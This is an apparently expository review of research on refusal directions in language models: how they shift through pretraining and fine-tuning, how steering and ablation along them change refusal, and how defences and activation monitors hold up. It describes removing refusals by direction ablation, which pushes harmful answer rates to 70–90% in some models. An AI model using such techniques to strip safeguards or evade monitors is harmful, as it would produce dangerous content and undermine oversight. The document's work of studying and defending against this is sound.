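- Later layers read the activations differently. Harmful requests still shift them mostly in the old direction, but later layers now respond to something else.
- The model has become harder to steer with any single direction.

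In an invented model with two numbers in its residual stream, harmless requests average (0, 0) before further training, harmful ones average (3, 0), and the log-odds of refusal are $2x_1 - 3$. If the feature rotates, the harmful average moves to (0, 3) and the log-odds become $2x_2 - 3$. If later layers use the activations differently, the harmful average might move only slightly, to (3, 1), while the log-odds become $6x_2 - 3$. In all three cases, the model refuses the average harmful request 95% of the time and the average harmless one 5% of the time.

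| Change | Cosine of old and native directions | Harmful minus harmless along the old direction | Steepness with the old vector | Steepness with the native vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Feature rotated | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Later layers read it differently | 0.95 | 3 | 0 | 1.9 |
| Harder to steer | high or low | high or low | near 0 | near 0 |

The "harder to steer" case can't occur under the formula. Adding the full difference in means moves the average activation for harmless requests to the average for harmful ones, so if refusal depended linearly on activations, the model would have to refuse. The case must therefore involve something nonlinear. For example, a model might have ten refusal signals, one for each kind of harmful request, and refuse when any of them is strong. A vector averaged over all ten kinds would contain only a tenth of each signal, so adding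 it might trigger none of them.

A vector can also seem to fail when only $\eta$ has changed, because a refusal rate near zero doesn't show how close a model is to refusing. If adding the vector raises the log-odds of refusal by 6, a refusal rate of 1% on harmless requests would rise to about 80%, but a rate of 0.01% would rise to only about 4%. Du and colleagues found a similarly large gap between the SFT and Instruct versions of Llama-3.1-8B (85% and 8%).

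Comparing whole curves helps avoid such mistakes and shows differences that disappear at high strength, as with the 11 category directions in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*.

### Steering later models with the SFT model's vector

Bhalla and colleagues compared dose-response curves in four model families: Llama-3.1-8B, OLMo 3 7B, OLMo 3.1 32B and Tulu 3 70B. They started from an SFT checkpoint in each family and trained it further with DPO. They also tried several variants of DPO meant to strengthen refusals:

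- Filtering drops some training pairs in which the preferred answer complies and the rejected one refuses.
- Reward shaping makes the model learn more from pairs in which the preferred answer is closer to a refusal. The researchers measured this closeness along the SFT model's refusal direction.
- Steering during training adds or subtracts the refusal vector while the model learns from some of the pairs.

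For each resulting model, they computed a difference-in-means vector from 800 harmful and benign prompts and scaled it to length one. They then steered each model on another 200 prompts, once with the SFT model's vector and once with its own, at a range of positive and negative strengths. A judge model, WildGuard, labeled each answer for refusal and harmfulness.

The native curve helps show whether an old vector failed because it is outdated or because the model has become harder to steer. The curves alone don't distinguish rotation from a change in how later layers use the activations, because the native vector works in both cases. In the invented example, the cosine and the separation along the old direction distinguish the two.

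In most cases the two curves were fairly similar, so the SFT model's vector still worked about as well as the native one. But the models' behaviour had changed a good deal. The table gives the average rate of harmful responses on a set of safety benchmarks, using the best setting for each variant.

| Model family | SFT | Plain DPO | DPO with filtering | DPO with reward shaping | DPO with the vector subtracted on preferred answers |
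|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15.7% | 21.7% | 15.6% | 4.0% | 5.9% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 12.0% | 13.2% | 5.8% | 1.4% | 9.4% |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 9.0% | 14.3% | 5.1% | 3.4% | 11.6% |
| Tulu 3 70B | 7.4% | 19.7% | 5.0% | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Plain DPO made all four models less safe, because some of the preferred answers in the data complied with harmful requests. Reward shaping made them safer than the SFT models. The SFT vector still worked in both cases, so a refusal direction can remain usable even when training changes how often the model refuses. In the simplified formula, training could have changed $\eta$ while leaving $w \cdot v$ largely unchanged.

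The one exception is the variant in the last column. For 3–10% of the training pairs, Bhalla and colleagues subtracted the refusal vector while the model learned from the preferred answer. They expected the model to compensate by learning to refuse more strongly. After training, both vectors were less effective at pushing the model towards compliance, so the model had become harder to steer. The SFT vector lost somewhat more of its effect than the native one, possibly because the direction had also changed.

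They suggest that the model learned to compensate for the intervention. This is plausible because it was trained to give the preferred answers with the vector subtracted, and subtracting the vector later had less effect. When they instead added the vector during training on the rejected answers, the final model stayed easier to steer.

The exception shows that training can make a model harder to steer, but it probably doesn't explain why a base model's direction would fail in a chat model, because ordinary post-training doesn't involve steering. The experiment also doesn't directly test base models, since it starts from SFT. It covers adding and subtracting vectors but not ablation, and "fairly similar" describes the curves rather than the result of a statistical test.

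### One direction from SFT onwards in OLMo 2

Labunets tested five released checkpoints of OLMo 2 1B: the base model, SFT, DPO, a first round of reinforcement learning and the final Instruct model. For each checkpoint, Labunets measured how much ablating its native direction lowered refusal on 60 harmful prompts. Ablation made almost no difference in the base model, which rarely refused. The other four models refused nearly all the prompts before ablation, and ablation lowered refusal in all four.

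The directions in those four models were closely aligned across the layers, and the vectors had similar lengths. A working refusal direction had therefore appeared by the end of SFT, and later training mostly preserved it.

Even so, ablation lowered refusal much less in the SFT model than in the three later ones, probably because the rest of the SFT model favours refusal more strongly. A change of direction is an unlikely cause because the directions agreed so closely, and vector length doesn't affect ablation. For example, suppose that ablation lowers the log-odds of refusal by 6 in both the SFT and the DPO model, from 8 to 2 in the SFT model and from 5 to −1 in the DPO model. Both refuse over 99% of harmful prompts before ablation, but afterwards the SFT model still refuses 88% of them and the DPO model only 27%.

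Other results fit this account. Plain DPO made models comply more often in all four model families that Bhalla and colleagues studied, so it may often reduce the margin by which a model refuses. Du and colleagues also found that the SFT version of Llama-3.1-8B was harder to ablate than the Instruct version. But self-repair could produce the same pattern if the SFT models compensate more strongly for a removed direction.

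Labunets calls the comparison descriptive because the stages differ in their data, objectives and number of training steps. It covers one small model, with each direction fitted and tested on the same 60 prompts. It also does not rule out a refusal mechanism in the base model that the difference in means fails to detect.

### How SFT could produce a shared direction

Labunets also proposes a reason why refusal training produces one dominant direction: many refusals begin with the same word. During SFT, the model learns to predict each token of an example answer. Let $r$ be the first token of a refusal, $w_r$ the vector that the model uses to score that token, $p$ its current probabilities for all tokens and $W$ the matrix containing all the scoring vectors. At the last layer, the gradient of the loss with respect to the activation is

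$$g = Wp - w_r.$$

A gradient descent step moves the activation towards $w_r$ and away from the average scoring vector of the tokens that the model currently predicts. If every refusal in the training data starts with "I", training pushes the activations for all harmful prompts towards the same vector. In earlier layers, the push also depends on the prompt, but much of it may still be the same across prompts.

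To measure how far a set of pushes shares one direction, Labunets uses the stable rank. For a matrix $M$ with one push per row,

$$\operatorname{sr}(M) = \frac{\lVert M\rVert_F^2}{\lVert M\rVert_2^2}.$$

The stable rank is the total squared length of the rows divided by the largest part of that total that lies along any single direction. It is 1 if all rows lie along one line, and higher if they spread evenly over several directions. If each row records only the first token of a refusal, with a separate coordinate for every possible token, the stable rank is 1 divided by the share of the most common token. It is 2 if half the refusals start with "I" and the other half with "Sorry", and 16 if 16 first tokens are equally common.

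Labunets then took a tiny training step on one prompt at a time and recorded how the activation changed. With refusals as the target answers, the average change at layer 7 pointed partly along the model's refusal direction. With harmful answers or random English words as targets, it pointed partly the opposite way. The changes for refusals had a stable rank of only about 1 to 3 across 60 prompts. Their main axis had an average cosine of 0.56 with the refusal direction. That is far above chance in 2,048 dimensions, but the two are still about 56° apart.

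This is evidence that training on refusals pushes many prompts in a common direction, but not that the training created that direction. Labunets measured the changes in the finished Instruct model, whose later layers already respond to its refusal direction, so a push towards refusal would probably follow that direction however the direction arose. Repeating the measurement in the base model, before any refusal training, would better test whether the training created it.

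If the account is right, it could help explain why an SFT model's direction partly works in Meta's Instruct model, even though different organisations trained the two models. Both started from the same base model, so they began with the same scoring vectors. If both sets of training data contained many refusals with the same opening words, training would have pushed the two models in similar directions. The derivation doesn't directly apply to preference optimisation or reinforcement learning, because their objectives are different.

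### Harmfulness directions from pretraining to the final model

A report posted on an online research forum covers more of training, using 39 checkpoints of OLMo 3 7B from the start of pretraining to the final Instruct model. It measures harmfulness, not refusal. At each checkpoint, the researchers took the difference between the mean activations on harmful and harmless prompts at layer 15. They did this for each of seven kinds of harm, such as hate speech and financial crime, and for all seven together.

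The refusal directions from different checkpoints fall into three groups by cosine similarity: early and middle pretraining, late pretraining up to the base model, and post-training. The largest single shift came between the base model and SFT, and it appeared for every kind of harm. The new direction then persisted through DPO to the final model. This agrees with the OLMo 2 result, although one can't tell from the report how the size of the shift relates to the amount of training between the two checkpoints.

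The researchers suspect that the model's representations changed broadly, because all seven directions changed together. The averages for harmless prompts also moved at the same times as those for harmful ones. A general rotation could cause this, but the researchers leave open whether a single transformation can explain the changes. Such a rotation would be hard to reconcile with the result for Llama-3.1-8B, where the base model's truthfulness direction kept its effect.

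A simpler explanation is that the difference in means also includes refusal after SFT. In the simplified model used earlier, the fitted direction is harmfulness $h$ plus a refusal component $r$ multiplied by the gap between the two refusal rates. If the gap is 0 in the base model, 0.90 after SFT and 0.95 in the final model, the cosine is 0.74 between base and SFT but above 0.99 between SFT and the final model. The fitted direction would therefore shift sharply at SFT and barely change afterward, even if $h$ and $r$ stayed fixed throughout. This can't explain the earlier shift between blocks of pretraining, because the model had not yet had any refusal training.

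The forum report also tests directions from six checkpoints as steering vectors in the final Instruct model. Without steering, that model refused about 31% of a balanced mix of harmful and harmless questions. Directions from the earliest checkpoints made it incoherent or didn't control refusal reliably. Directions from about step 100,000 of pretraining onward began to affect refusal predictably. Those from post-training were much more effective, and adding even a small amount of one greatly increased refusal.

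This is modest evidence of forward transfer. The instruction data that OLMo 3's developers added late in base training can't be the only source of that transfer, because step 100,000 came well before that phase. Transfer worked mainly when adding a direction, which could raise refusal from 31% to nearly 100%. Subtracting it lowered refusal only slightly, partly because a 31% baseline left less room to fall than to rise. The researchers interpret the limited effect of subtraction as a sign that harmfulness is only one cause of refusal.

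Even at the start of training, before the model had learned anything, a direction separated harmful from harmless prompts very well. But when the researchers had a language model reword the test prompts, AUC at early checkpoints fell to roughly 0.6–0.8 for some kinds of harm. The early directions therefore partly tracked particular words, and some of the movement between checkpoints could reflect a change in how the model represents those words.

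### Training the same base models in different ways

Released checkpoints can't isolate the effect of a training method, because each stage also brings new data. Nguyen and colleagues tried to separate the two by training the base versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B in three ways:

- SFT on ordinary example answers.
- Reasoning-augmented SFT, in which the example answers to safety-related prompts first reason about whether the request is harmful.
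- ORPO, a form of preference optimisation that starts directly from the base model and needs no separate reference model.

In Llama, the share of unsafe answers on the StrongREJECT benchmark was 65.5% for the base model, 34.3% with SFT, 6.7% with reasoning-augmented SFT and 1.2% with ORPO. In every model family, the trained models' refusal directions differed from one another and from the base model's. The SFT and ORPO directions were closer to each other than either was to the reasoning-augmented SFT direction. In Gemma's late layers, for example, the cosine similarity between the SFT and ORPO directions fell only from 0.8 to 0.72.

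To check whether these differences were noise, the researchers refitted each direction on 64 random resamples of the prompts. The cosines between fits of the same model stayed above 0.9, except in the early and middle layers of the post-trained Qwen models, where they were 0.7–0.8. A cosine of 0.75 between two differently trained Qwen models in those layers could therefore come largely from the choice of prompts. In the other two families, a value that low would be stronger evidence of a real difference.

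Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the training objective shapes the refusal direction, not just the data, but their comparison doesn't fully support this. Reasoning-augmented SFT, the method that stood out most, has the same objective as ordinary SFT, which is to imitate the example answers, and only the answers differ. ORPO also used different data. Both forms of SFT used 16,000 ordinary instructions and 4,000 safety-related prompts, while ORPO used 11,179 examples with paired answers, which the researchers built from the safety data.

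The direction after reasoning-augmented SFT may differ from the other two because of how the answers open. After this training, Gemma and Qwen begin their answers to both harmful and harmless requests with a marker that opens a reasoning passage. Just before the answer, the model doesn't yet need to represent whether it will refuse, so a difference in means taken there could reflect harmfulness more and refusal less. Labunets's account of SFT also predicts a different direction when answers open with a different token. But the marker can't be the whole explanation, because Llama's answers to direct harmful requests often lacked it and Llama's direction after reasoning-augmented SFT still differed from the other two.

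### Dose-response curves for different training methods

In the same experiment, the researchers added each Gemma and Qwen model's native direction at several layers, varied the steering strength, and measured unsafe answers to 250 adversarial prompts. The table leaves out Llama because even moderate steering destroyed its general ability. At strength 10, the SFT version's accuracy on a knowledge test fell from 35.5% to zero.

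| Model and training | Unsafe answers at strength 0 | Strength 10 | Strength 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, SFT | 43.2% | 40.0% | 35.2% |
| Gemma, reasoning-augmented SFT | 36.0% | 29.6% | 17.2% |
| Gemma, ORPO | 3.2% | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| Qwen, SFT | 32.8% | 15.6% | 5.6% |
| Qwen, ORPO | 16.4% | 11.6% | 7.6% |
| Qwen, reasoning-augmented SFT | 32.4% | 28.4% | 30.8% |

Two of these curves are nearly flat, for different reasons. The curve for Gemma with ORPO is flat because the model gave almost no unsafe answers to begin with, so adding the refusal direction could reduce them only slightly. Subtracting the direction still lowered mistaken refusals of harmless prompts from 31.6% to 20.4%.

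Qwen with reasoning-augmented SFT still gave many unsafe answers, and steering with its native direction barely reduced them. The small dip at strength 10 could be noise, since the standard error with 250 prompts is about 3 points. The model seems to have become harder to steer, but the choice of layers might also explain the result. The researchers steered it in layers 31–35 of 36, where the direction was largest relative to the activations. Arditi and colleagues exclude the last fifth of the layers when they select a direction, and an earlier layer might have worked better here too.

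Reasoning before the answer doesn't always block steering. In Gemma, reasoning-augmented SFT gave the largest drop of the three methods, 18.8 points, when the researchers steered in layers 22–26, but only about 5 points in later layers. The same steering strength may not be an equally large intervention in different models, so the numbers are more useful for judging whether steering has any effect than for ranking the methods. The highest strengths can also make a model less accurate. Qwen with SFT kept its accuracy on the knowledge test at strength 10, but its accuracy had dropped from 59% to 30% by strength 20.

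Nguyen and colleagues also looked for differences in the parts of the model that turn a harmful request into a refusal. They replaced a component's activation on a harmful prompt with its activation on a harmless one, and measured how far this moved the model from refusal tokens towards compliance tokens:

$$\Delta = \frac{L(\text{patched}) - L(\text{harmful})}{L(\text{harmless}) - L(\text{harmful})}.$$

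$L$ is the difference between the scores of the most likely refusal and compliance tokens. A value of 1 means the replacement makes the model respond as it does to the harmless prompt, and a negative value means the component was suppressing refusal.

In Llama, a single attention head in layer 30 had the largest effect after SFT (−0.33). After reasoning-augmented SFT, the MLP in layer 31 had the largest effect (+0.90), and after ORPO the effect was spread over several MLPs. In Qwen, MLPs mattered most under all three methods, but some supported refusal after SFT and ORPO while the corresponding MLPs opposed it after reasoning-augmented SFT.

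These results suggest that training changes both where the fitted direction points and how late layers process refusal. They don't show that the same activations would now lead to different behaviour, because each model received its own activations. Passing one model's activations to another model's later layers would test this more directly. The measure also depends on particular refusal and compliance tokens, and the components come from the last few layers, so some of the differences may be in the model's wording rather than in whether it refuses.

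## What further fine-tuning does to an aligned model's direction

The "original" model here is the chat model before further fine-tuning, not the base model. Because it already refuses, researchers can confirm that its refusal direction works before they train it further. If the direction later stops working, a poor initial fit can't be the reason, as it could be for a base model.

### The original direction often still works

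Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Surface Alignment*, ran the most direct test. They gave chat models further safety training in several ways, then ablated either the original model's direction or the native one. The methods were:

- Refusal training, in which the model imitates refusals of harmful requests.
- Recovery training, which adds examples where an answer starts harmfully and then turns into a refusal.
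- Latent adversarial training, in which the model learns to resist disturbances to its activations.
- Circuit breakers, which train the model to disrupt its own activations on harmful requests.

The table gives the share of harmful requests that each model answered harmfully after ablation. Without ablation, the share was at most 0.6% in every row.

| Original model | Further training | Original direction ablated | Native direction ablated |
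|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Refusal training | 70.8% | 83.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | Recovery training | 76.6% | 77.7% |
| Llama 3 8B | Latent adversarial training | 87.5% | 91.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | Circuit breakers | 48.0% | 1.2% |
| Gemma 7B | Refusal training | 75.6% | 77.5% |
| Gemma 7B | Recovery training | 76.6% | 77.4% |
| Gemma 7B | Circuit breakers | 27.8% | 39.5% |
| Llama 2 7B | Refusal training | 20.7% | 73.3% |
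| Llama 2 7B | Recovery training | 16.3% | 80.6% |
| Llama 2 7B | Circuit breakers | 7.9% | 66.0% |

Except with circuit breakers, the original direction kept at least 85% of the native direction's effect in Llama 3 and Gemma. In Llama 2, it kept only 12–28% under all three methods. Refusal training used the same data for every model, so the difference must come partly from the starting model.

In Llama 3 with circuit breakers, the original model's direction worked far better than the one fitted in the new model. The native direction's performance is therefore not a reliable upper bound on how well a direction can work. The new fit may have mostly captured the disruption that circuit-breaker training causes on harmful requests.

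### Drift and a penalty against it

Fine-tuning on harmless data can also weaken refusal. In *Anchoring Refusal Direction*, Du, Fan and colleagues (2025) trained the chat versions of Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B on 6,659 reasoning examples and 10,000 everyday dialogues. (They are not the Du and colleagues who tested base models' directions.) At several checkpoints, they recomputed the difference-in-means direction in every layer and measured its cosine similarity to the original direction in that layer.

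The direction drifted during all ten passes through the data, but it moved most during the first. The researchers suggest this is because the high loss at the start of training causes large changes to the weights. Drift grew with depth in the Llama models and was greatest in the middle layers of Qwen2.

To test whether drift causes the loss of safety, they added a penalty to the ordinary training loss:

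$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}} + \alpha \sum_{l}\sum_{j} \big|\, r^{(l)}\cdot x_{j}^{(l)} - r^{(l)}\cdot x_{j,0}^{(l)} \,\big|.$$

Here $r^{(l)}$ is the original refusal direction in layer $l$, $x_j^{(l)}$ is the current activation at token $j$ of the example answer, and $x_{j,0}^{(l)}$ is the original model's activation at the same token. The penalty applies only to changes in activations along the original refusal direction.

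A light penalty throughout training ($\alpha$ of 0.1 or 0.2) made the models safer without reducing what they learned, while a strong one ($\alpha$ of 1 or 2) made them safer still but reduced the gains on the reasoning task. Since the direction moves most at the start of training, the researchers also tried a warm-up stage with the strong penalty, followed by ordinary training. About four passes of warm-up were enough for the Llama models, but Qwen2 needed about sixteen. In the table, "harmful" is the average share of answers to harmful prompts without a stock refusal phrase, and "task" is accuracy on reasoning questions. Four of the six prompt sets used jailbreaks, prompts written to get around refusal.

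| Training | Llama 2, harmful | Llama 2, task | Llama 3, harmful | Llama 3, task | Qwen2, harmful | Qwen2, task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.1% | 41.6% | 5.7% | 73.6% | 18.9% | 63.4% |
| No penalty | 61.2% | 66.0% | 71.3% | 76.6% | 69.1% | 75.0% |
| Light penalty throughout | 28.8% | 66.2% | 62.7% | 76.4% | 36.3% | 74.8% |
| Strong penalty in warm-up only | 20.5% | 66.4% | 37.9% | 77.0% | 33.5% | 75.6% |
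| Strong penalty in warm-up only, plus 1,000 safety examples | 12.9% | 67.0% | 9.2% | 76.2% | 17.6% | 76.0% |

The penalty also kept the cosines closer to 1. Du, Fan and colleagues conclude that drift is one of the main causes of the loss of safety. The results support this, but a penalty in every layer also restrains training in other ways, and the researchers did not compare it with an equal penalty along a random direction. Safety examples alone cut the harmful share in Llama 2 from 61.2% to 35.3%. The researchers also did not add or ablate the original direction after training, so a low cosine in these models doesn't establish that that direction had become stale.

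### Length, rotation and ablation measured separately

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, found that models with more drift did not refuse less, so drift is not a reliable sign of lost refusal. They trained Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B chat models on three tasks in sequence: writing code, summarising German news and answering science questions.

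Some runs used only the task data. Others also included 500 safety examples, about two-thirds of them harmful requests. In one version of these runs, the model learned to imitate the example answers, which refused the harmful requests. In another, it learned to match the original model's output scores on the same examples. A third version combined both methods.

After each task, the researchers refitted the difference in means at a fixed layer and position, then measured its length, its cosine with the original direction, and the fraction of refusals that disappeared when they ablated it. The table gives averages over three task orders.

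The fifth column follows from two of the others. If $\delta$ is the new difference in means and $\hat r_0$ is the original direction at length one, the gap between harmful and harmless averages along the original direction is

$$\hat r_0 \cdot \delta = \lVert\delta\rVert\cos\theta.$$

| Model and training | Refusal of harmful prompts | Cosine with original | Length | Gap along original direction | Refusals removed by native ablation |
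|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, original | 72% | 1.00 | 2.89 | 2.89 | 42% |
| Mistral, tasks only | 15% | 0.74 | 2.08 | 1.53 | −29% |
| Mistral, imitated answers | 99% | 0.72 | 2.44 | 1.75 | 19% |
| Mistral, matched outputs | 70% | 0.98 | 2.92 | 2.85 | 32% |
| Mistral, both | 94% | 0.96 | 2.85 | 2.74 | 30% |
| Llama 3, original | 97% | 1.00 | 2.77 | 2.77 | 69% |
| Llama 3, tasks only | 64% | 0.89 | 2.43 | 2.17 | 65% |
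| Llama 3, imitated answers | 100% | 0.83 | 2.51 | 2.08 | 6% |
| Llama 3, matched outputs | 98% | 1.00 | 2.79 | 2.78 | 71% |
| Llama 3, both | 95% | 0.99 | 2.76 | 2.74 | 54% |

None of the measures tracks lost refusal. In both model families, the direction rotated most in the model that refused most. Vector length comes closest, because the models trained only on tasks had both the shortest vectors and the lowest refusal rates, but the models that refused almost everything had the second-shortest vectors. The gap along the original direction has the same problem.

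A model's refusal rate doesn't predict the effect of ablation either. Task training cut Llama 3's refusal rate by a third, yet native ablation still removed 65% of the remaining refusals, so the model still relied on a direction close to the original one. After training to imitate refusals, Llama 3 refused every test prompt, but ablation removed only 6% of those refusals, even though the direction still separated the prompts used to fit it. Refusal could depend on another layer or direction, or the model could favour refusal so strongly that removing one signal isn't enough to prevent it.

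The negative value for Mistral isn't informative. The model refused only about 9 of the 60 test prompts, and the value averaged −26% across three training runs with different random seeds, with a standard deviation of 36 points.

Preserving the direction isn't always desirable. Training Mistral to match its original outputs kept the direction almost unchanged, but harmful answers on the HarmBench benchmark fell only from 52% to 47%. Training it to imitate safe answers cut them to 1%, but the model then refused 66% of a set of difficult harmless prompts instead of 13%.

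*RefusalGuard* (2026) offers a way to separate two changes that a single cosine can confuse. Harmful prompts may activate the original refusal directions less, or the directions fitted in the new model may differ from the original ones. For the second change, it compares two sets of $k$ perpendicular directions, the columns of $B_0$ and $B_t$:

$$\text{Drift}(B_0,B_t) = 1 - \tfrac{1}{k}\lVert B_0^{\top}B_t\rVert_*.$$

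The norm is the sum of the matrix's singular values, so with one direction the measure is $1-|\cos\theta|$. This measure can stay near zero even as harmful prompts activate those directions less and less.

### When the best layer changes

A comparison at one layer can also miss a change in where a direction works best. In *Dynamic Adversarial Fine-Tuning Reorganizes Refusal Geometry*, Lan, Li and colleagues (2026) compared R2D2 with ordinary SFT on conversations. R2D2 is a defence that trains a model on jailbreaks and updates them as the model changes. Both runs started from Mistral 7B's base model, but the researchers measured drift from the first checkpoint that refused consistently, which was step 30 for R2D2 and step 5 for SFT.

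At each checkpoint, the researchers searched for the best refusal direction using a rule similar to COSMIC's. They excluded any direction whose removal changed the model's answers to safe prompts too much.

| Checkpoint | Successful attacks, R2D2 | Successful attacks, SFT | Safe prompts refused, R2D2 | Best layer, R2D2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0% | 64.0% | 100% | 24 |
| Step 50 | 0% | 50.5% | 100% | 23 |
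| Step 100 | 0% | 57.0% | 100% | 24 |
| Step 250 | 3.5% | 58.8% | 66.4% | 0 |
| Step 500 | 25.0% | 57.8% | 22.8% | 0 |

By step 500, the candidate directions had rotated by up to 53° under SFT and 43° under R2D2, yet the SFT model was much easier to attack. Lan and colleagues conclude that the amount of drift can't explain robustness, and that R2D2 instead moves the best point of control from a late layer to the first.

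The first conclusion is well supported for these two runs. The second is weaker, because the direction in layer 0 doesn't behave like a refusal direction. Removing the three main directions in that layer at step 500 raised refusal of safe prompts from 22.8% to 96.8%, when it should have lowered it. The selected candidate's score had also fallen from about 1.9 to 1.1. Lan and colleagues point out that directions in late layers can still separate harmful from safe prompts even when removing them causes too many side effects to pass the rule. So the best layer may have changed because the late candidates became unusable, not because refusal moved to layer 0.

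The original direction can still be useful when the best layer moves. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) reports that fine-tuning can shift both the layer and the token position at which the standard method finds a direction. The researchers added the original direction at the new layer in a Llama 2 chat model fine-tuned on medical data, and the success rate of an automated attack fell from 31% to 4%.

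### Training against one fixed direction

Xie and colleagues use the original direction in a defence called DeepRefusal. They compute the direction once, then train the model to refuse harmful requests while they randomly ablate that direction. They select each layer with probability $p$, and each token position within a selected layer with probability $p$, so they ablate any one activation with probability $p^2$.

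The table gives results for Llama 3 8B. The middle columns show the trained model's harmful answers after ablation, and the last column shows how often it refused harmless prompts.

| $p$ in training | Original direction ablated | Native direction ablated | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76.6% | 77.7% | 20.0% |
| 0.1 | 56.6% | 79.7% | 22.0% |
| 0.3 | 11.1% | 73.5% | 23.5% |
| 0.5 | 0.4% | 3.3% | 28.5% |
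| 0.7 | 0.2% | 0.0% | 40.5% |
| 1 | 0.2% | 0.0% | 49.5% |

After training at $p = 0.3$, the model no longer depends on the original direction, but it still depends heavily on another that the standard method can find. A defence tested only against the original direction would look much stronger than it is. At $p = 0.5$, ablating either direction has little effect.

The method works only if the model uses the original direction for at least part of training, since removing an unused vector would teach it nothing. Xie and colleagues also tried updating the direction during training, but they found that the recomputed directions were very unstable and often failed the addition and ablation tests. A model trained with them gave harmful answers to 69.3% of requests after ablation of the original direction and 75.8% after ablation of the native one.

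How well DeepRefusal works also depends on how the tester fits the new direction. Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, tested a DeepRefusal version of Llama 3 8B. The model gave harmful answers in 16.0% of cases when they ablated a newly fitted difference-in-means direction, and in 37.5% when they ablated a direction fitted by gradient descent.

### Building several directions

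Coalson and Hong propose a defence meant to keep a model refusing after the loss of any one direction. They repeat three steps ten times: fit a new refusal direction by gradient descent, ablate it together with all the earlier ones, and train the model to refuse harmful requests under that ablation. A separate loss keeps answers to harmless requests close to the original model's.

In Llama 3 8B, ablating all ten directions at once raised the rate of harmful answers from 0% to only 1%. The same ablation raised the rate to 97% in a variant trained with only the newest direction ablated in each round. The first model must therefore have learned to refuse without any of the ten. The training rewards this, so the result doesn't establish that each of the ten could sustain refusal alone.

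The researchers also checked which of the ten directions still had an effect in the finished models. They added each one separately to the activations on harmless prompts and measured how often the model still complied. They also tested whether each direction was more active on harmful prompts than on harmless ones.

| Model | Compliance below 80% | Compliance below 50% | Compliance below 10% | More active on harmful prompts |
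|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 5 | 3 | 3 | 8 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 6 | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 4 | 2 | 2 | 7 |

Seven or eight of the ten directions still carried some information about harm, but only two to four could make the model refuse more than half of harmless prompts. These counts don't show how much of its effect each direction lost after the round that produced it.

### Evidence against a separate safety subspace

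In *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) challenge the assumption behind drift penalties that training can leave the part of the model responsible for safety alone while changing the rest. For five Llama and Qwen models, they subtracted the base model's weights from the chat model's and found the directions in which the weights had changed most. If these directions were specific to safety, they should matter more for harmful fine-tuning than for useful fine-tuning.

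Researchers fine-tuned models on maths problems or on harmful answers, then kept only the part of each change that lay along the main alignment directions. Keeping the part along these directions preserved more of the maths gains than keeping the part along random ones, but also more of the harmful behaviour. Removing the alignment directions from a model trained on 80% maths and 20% harmful data reduced both the maths gains and the harmful behaviour.

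The researchers also compared activations on maths prompts with activations on two sets of harmful prompts. For each set they found the directions that account for most of the activations' total squared length, and measured the overlap between two such subspaces as

$$\text{overlap} = \frac{\lVert Q_V^{\top}Q_W\rVert_F^2}{\min(k_V,k_W)},$$

where the columns of $Q_V$ and $Q_W$ are $k_V$ and $k_W$ perpendicular unit vectors. The value is 1 for identical subspaces and 0 for perpendicular ones. The two harmful sets did not always overlap more with each other than with the maths prompts.

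This overlap test doesn't support Ponkshe and colleagues' conclusion that safety isn't linearly separable. Suppose harmful prompts sit near +3 on one axis and harmless ones near −3. Both sets span the same axis, so their overlap is 1, yet a linear probe separates them perfectly. Or suppose two 100-dimensional subspaces share 99 dimensions. Their overlap is 0.99, but the remaining dimension could still drive refusal. The researchers also measured activations at the last token of the generated answer, whereas refusal directions usually come from activations just before the answer starts.

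The weight experiments are a stronger objection to defences that block or filter broad parts of a weight update. They don't rule out protecting one direction per layer, as Du, Fan and colleagues did, but the strong penalty reduced task performance, which suggests that even protecting one direction interferes with learning.

### Re-checking a monitor after training

Different checks on an updated model show whether an old direction still detects harmful requests and whether it still controls refusal:

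| Check on the updated model | What success establishes |
|---|---|
| Fit a new probe | The model still represents the distinction linearly |
| Score new labelled prompts with the old vector and compute AUC | The old direction still ranks harmful prompts above harmless ones |
| Apply the old threshold to those scores | The monitor still catches enough harmful prompts without too many false alarms |
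| Add the old vector on harmless prompts | The old direction can still cause refusal |
| Ablate the old vector on harmful prompts | Refusal still depends on the old direction |

A high cosine similarity with the new direction can't replace any of these checks. Success with a new probe shows that the information survived fine-tuning, but not that an old probe would still detect it. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) trained models to avoid activations that a probe would flag as harmful. Probes fitted from scratch afterwards still separated harmful from benign examples about as well as before, although some later layers became harder to monitor in runs that kept retraining the probe during fine-tuning.

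The threshold needs a separate check because detection can fall sharply even when AUC falls only modestly. In Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's Mistral model trained only on tasks, the gap between harmful and harmless prompts along the original direction shrank from 2.89 to 1.53. If scores within each class are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and harmless prompts still average zero, a threshold that flags 1% of harmless prompts would have caught 71% of harmful ones before training but would catch only 21% afterwards. AUC would fall from 0.98 to 0.86.

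Where a monitor reads the activations may also affect how long it keeps working. Laubrock found that base-model probes transferred well to post-trained models at positions within the text being judged, but less well at the position where the answer forms. Many scores at the text positions were at their maximum, so a small loss would probably not have shown up, and the tasks didn't involve refusal. This is a reason to test a refusal monitor on both the request's own tokens and the markers after it, using prompts hard enough that the original monitor makes some mistakes.

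The two control checks need the same comparisons with native and random directions as any other transfer test. The ablation check would reveal little about the Llama 3 model that imitated refusals, because even ablating its native direction had little effect. The old direction might still work well for monitoring that model.
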